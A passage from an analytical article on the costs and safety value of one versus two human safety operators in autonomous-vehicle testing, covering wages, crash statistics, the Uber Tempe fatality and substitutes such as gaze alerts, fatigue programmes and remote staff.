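|---|---|---|---|
| $20 (Waymo's staffing agency, 2018) | $28.57 | $1.90 | $0.99 |
| $23.91 (US average, 2026) | $34.16 | $2.28 | $1.18 |
| $28 (Los Angeles, 2025) | $40.00 | $2.67 | $1.38 |
| $29 (San Francisco, 2025) | $41.43 | $2.76 | $1.43 |

These estimates are probably too low. An agency adds its own charge, and companies pay operators for breaks and briefings, when the car covers no miles. A second person also costs more at night, when the operator is most likely to need help staying awake. Tesla's *AI Safety Operator*, a June 2026 advertisement for test drivers in Chicago, lists no base wage but offers 10 to 15 percent extra for afternoon and night shifts.

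### How far the same staff goes

Moving from two operators per car to one can, in principle, double the hours of driving that the same staff can cover. Uber had 254 operators in Tempe, but its 40 cars there could be driven for at most about 6,200 hours a week in total, so the gain depended on how much of their paid time operators could spend in a car.

| Share of a 40-hour week spent in the car | Car-hours a week with two people | Car-hours a week with one |
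|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,100 | 6,200 (the cars run out first) |
| 60% | 3,050 | 6,100 |
| 30% | 1,500 | 3,050 |

Switching to single crews would have increased driving by only about a fifth if operators had spent all their paid time in the cars, but would have doubled it if they had spent 60 percent or less there. Vasquez averaged less than three hours of driving per shift, which suggests a share of about 30 percent. If breaks, inspections and reports filled the rest of her shift, the switch did double Uber's driving hours. But if she was waiting for an available car, Uber could have put her in someone else's passenger seat at almost no extra cost.

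Company-wide figures suggest that Uber had enough operators to put two people in each car for most of its test miles. In late 2017 it claimed 84,000 miles a week, which would take about 2,900 car-hours at 29 mph or 5,600 at 15 mph. Two-person crews would have needed to work between 5,800 and 11,200 hours. The roughly 400 operators that CityLab reported in March 2018 were paid for about 16,000 hours a week, assuming a 40-hour week. The comparison is loose because Uber was hiring quickly between those dates and the mileage may exclude manual driving.

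At the 2018 wage and that mileage, a second person in every car would have cost Uber $4 million to $8 million a year.

### When a second person pays for themselves

At $2.33 a mile, a second person pays for themselves if they prevent one $10 million loss every 4.3 million miles ($10 million divided by $2.33).

The US Department of Transportation puts a higher value than that on preventing a death. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets the value at $14.2 million in 2025 prices, and at $10.5 million for 2018. This "value of a statistical life" is the total people would pay for many small reductions in risk that together would be expected to prevent one death. To justify being paid the average US wage for 2026, a second person would have to prevent one death every 6.2 million miles at 15 mph, or every 12 million at 29 mph.

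That standard is hard to meet if the car is already fairly safe. American roads had 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, or one every 91 million miles, according to a federal announcement reproduced in the Presidential Prayer Team's *Transportation Department Reports Reduction in Traffic Fatalities in 2025*. If a test car with a lone operator were as safe as the average American car, a second person who prevented every death would cost between $107 million and $207 million per life saved. Preventing deaths would justify the cost on its own only if the car with a lone operator killed people at least 8 to 15 times as often as ordinary traffic does.

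Uber's record was worse than that, with one death in about three million miles. But a single death is too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely, and it could have been anywhere from one in 540,000 miles to one in 118 million. A second person would have been well worth the cost at the higher rate even if they prevented only one death in ten, while at the lower rate even preventing every death would not have covered the cost.

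Preventing injuries and damage would add to the benefit, but only slightly in a mature fleet. In Waymo's 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019, an extra lookout might have prevented at most four more contacts, none of them likely to cause a severe injury. At today's average wage, a second person for all those miles would have cost $7 million to $14 million, or about $2 million to $3.5 million for each minor contact prevented.

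A company's own losses from a crash can also exceed the official value of a life. After the crash, Uber stopped road testing for nine months and closed its Tempe site. Its self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees, according to the NTSB. If the halt wasted just one month of each employee's time, the loss would be about $8 million at the average private-sector cost of $46.89 an hour, and engineers cost more than that. Uber could therefore have had a sound financial case for a second person even without counting the value of the life. That case is hard to make because the cost of a second person appears in the accounts every week, but the savings from a prevented crash don't.

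### Why no fleet can measure the benefit

Suppose lone operators had one fatal crash every three million miles and a second person halved that rate. A company would need to drive about 147 million miles with each crew size to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. It would expect 49 fatal crashes with lone operators and about 24 with pairs. No company could continue such a trial past the first few deaths. A trial with a safer car would require billions of miles.

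Waymo drove over 20 million miles on public roads between 2009 and 2020, according to Schwall and colleagues. That is less than a tenth of the 294 million miles that the two halves of the trial would need. Waymo also kept changing its software, routes and crews, so even a much longer record would not isolate the effect of crew size. A company can measure attention far sooner than deaths, but then it has to estimate how many crashes the extra attention prevents.

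### Miles in development, fares in a service

During development, a company pays its crews to produce miles and data. Leaked documents quoted by CityLab show Uber moving much of its fleet from carrying passengers to "accumulating miles and gathering data". Cutting the crew from two people to one makes each mile cheaper, but the company still pays for the car, its sensors and the engineers who use the data.

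In a paid service, the crew's wages come out of the fare. At the average US wage, a monitor costs about $34 an hour, so at Tesla's opening fare of $4.20, a car would need eight rides an hour just to cover the monitor. No robotaxi is likely to manage that in city traffic. Cutting a two-person crew to one would not solve this problem, so companies running paid services are under pressure to remove the last person as well. Investors add to that pressure because they value a service that can grow without hiring someone for every car.

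There is little evidence that cost decided any crew size. Uber told the NTSB that single operators let it run more cars, a motive closely related to cost, but the company denied that cost was a factor. Waymo's reported reduction in crew size in 2018 has no stated reason. Tesla's motives are inferred from its promises and deadlines.

Waymo also had a safety reason for wanting nobody at the wheel. Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022) reports that volunteers often grew distracted or tired in the early days of Google's self-driving project, even though the company had told them to pay attention. Waymo concluded that software needing no human help would be the safest solution.

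### What the substitutes can supply

When Uber returned to the road in December 2018, it added several of the cheaper measures alongside a second person, so its experience cannot show whether they could have replaced that person. A second person can catch missed hazards, keep the operator attentive and take over other tasks. The cheaper measures do some of these things much better than others.

| Measure | Catches hazards the operator misses | Keeps the operator attentive | Removes other tasks |
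|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze alerts with supervisor review | No | Yes, if inattention shows in the eyes | No |
| Shorter time at the wheel | No | Partly | No |
| Fatigue programme | No | Mainly against sleepiness | No; alertness tasks add some |
| Logging after the drive | No | By removing a reason to look down | Yes |
| Remote staff who answer the car's requests | Only if the system asks for help | No | A little |

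Automatic emergency braking, which Uber also switched back on, is the exception among cheap measures, because it can catch a hazard by itself.

### Gaze alerts and supervisors

Uber installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds. It also sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video and decided whether to act. Uber described the system as a coaching tool.

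The chime alone might not have saved Elaine Herzberg. Vasquez's last downward glance began about six seconds before impact. If the chime had sounded after three seconds, and she had taken half a second to look up and another 1.7 seconds to brake, as she did in the crash, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 23 mph instead of 39. A chime after two seconds would have given Vasquez time to stop. But a shorter limit produces more false alarms, since an operator has good reasons to look at mirrors and side streets.

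The reports to a supervisor would have been more useful, but only if the supervisor checked them during the shift. Vasquez's 26.5-second glance came more than 20 minutes before the crash, which left enough time for a supervisor to see the video and call her.

Reviewing alerts would cost about $1 per car-hour, compared with $34 for a second person. This assumes that each car produces five alerts an hour and each alert takes 20 seconds to review, so 40 cars would need slightly more than one full-time reviewer. The alert rate is a guess, but even reviewing ten times as many alerts would cost less than a third as much as a second person. The reviewer also provides the individual feedback that reduced loafing in experiments.

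A camera cannot show whether someone looking at the road is thinking about it. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* describes an attempt to narrow this gap by comparing the direction of the operator's head with the positions of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. Seven people acting as safety drivers completed 25 laps in Sydney, and the software rated their attention at a busy junction as low on 10 laps and regular on 15. Their attention declined as they grew used to the technology.

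The software behind those ratings used a method that sorts any data into two groups, so "low" means lower than on other laps and does not establish that anyone missed a hazard. The software also tracked heads instead of eyes and was not designed to detect drowsiness.

### Shorter time at the wheel

Uber cut the time each person could spend in the driver's seat from ten hours per shift to four, and required a break after two hours instead of four and a half. These limits give vigilance less time to decline, though detection in Mackworth's experiments fell within half an hour. They would not have affected the Tempe crash, which happened about 45 minutes after Vasquez began driving.

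Under the four-hour limit, a company with lone operators would need two of them to keep a car on the road for eight hours, each driving for half the shift. Unless the company had other work for them, it would pay the same wages as for a two-person crew. Two people in one car can swap seats after four hours, so the limit adds almost nothing to the cost of a two-person crew.

Other companies' job advertisements suggest longer hours. Transdev's in Los Angeles lists six to eight hours of operating and evaluating a car, and Tesla's in Chicago lists six to eight hours of driving a day. However, the Tesla job involves a driver-assistance system, and neither advertisement specifies how often people take breaks.

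### Fatigue programmes

Before the crash, Uber had no dedicated fatigue policy. The NTSB found only a memo from February 2018, which reminded supervisors that tired operators could go home without being disciplined. Uber later adopted a policy modelled on a North American programme for commercial drivers and trained its operators to manage fatigue.

Waymo had a fatigue programme for its operators by 2020, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (2022) proposed a fuller system for preventing, monitoring and mitigating fatigue. Under this system, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022), operators learn to recognise tiredness and regularly rate their own alertness in an online survey, which Waymo does not intend as a measure of performance.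 Supervisors can respond with a break, some exercise or different work for the day.

A monitoring system in the car can sound a tone, vibrate the seat and flash a light. It can also send live video to a person elsewhere, who judges whether the operator is tired. During monotonous stretches, the operator or the software can start a short mental task. These tasks apparently include questions about the weather or road conditions that the operator answers with a button on the steering wheel.

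These tasks do part of what a talkative colleague does. They interrupt the monotony, as the telephone message did for Mackworth's observers, and a question about the road gives the operator a reason to look at it. A correct answer shows that the operator is awake, but they may still miss a cyclist a moment later. Each task also takes a little of the operator's attention while it lasts.

Waymo's system includes a second alert in case an operator switches the automation off by accident. The operator who apparently dozed off in Mountain View in 2018 didn't respond to either of two alerts, so the live video and earlier checks for tiredness are probably more useful than a second alert. Francesca Favaro, who leads Waymo's work on safety best practice, told Axios that cameras help but that technology alone is not the solution.

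Waymo drew on more than ten years of road operations to design the programme. But neither CleanTechnica nor Axios reports how much the programme reduced drowsiness or missed hazards, so the case for it rests mainly on how it is supposed to work. It also addresses a different problem from the one in Tempe, where the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue.

### Logging after the drive

Uber's plan to annotate interventions at base, using the car's logs, replaces almost all of the event tagger's note-taking. The operator no longer has to look at a tablet, and the person writing the notes can pause and replay the recording.

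Whether logging after the drive saves money depends on how often the operator takes over. If each annotation takes two minutes and the car averages 29 mph, an hour of driving at Uber's target of 13 miles per intervention would create less than five minutes of office work. CityLab cites a leaked report from March 2017 in which Uber's cars averaged 0.67 miles between interventions on one Tempe loop. At that rate, an hour of driving would create almost an hour and a half of office work, and a tagger in the car would be cheaper. Logging after the drive therefore saves money only once the software is reasonably reliable, which is also when complacency becomes more likely.

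### Remote staff

Remote staff mostly give advice when a car cannot proceed or its software cannot reliably determine what to do. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that they generally do not steer, brake or accelerate, although Tesla's staff can drive a car slowly.

A system that relies on the software to request human help cannot catch an error that the software has not detected. In Tempe, Uber's system did not identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, so nothing would have triggered a request while there was still time to help.

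Communication delays are a smaller obstacle. The companies that gave the senator figures reported average one-way delays of between 100 and at least 300 milliseconds. At Motional, video took 300 milliseconds to reach the remote worker and a reply took 80. A car at 44 mph travels about 25 feet in those 380 milliseconds, compared with about 155 feet in the 2.4 seconds that a typical supervisor of automation needs to react.

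Remote staff can also introduce errors. The companies told the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But the NTSB found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

A remote worker who watched one car's video continuously might notice a pedestrian whom both the software and the operator had missed. That worker would cost about as much as a second person in the passenger seat, but would have a narrower view and see events after a delay. Assigning several cars to each worker would reduce the cost, but the worker might be looking at another screen when the pedestrian appeared.
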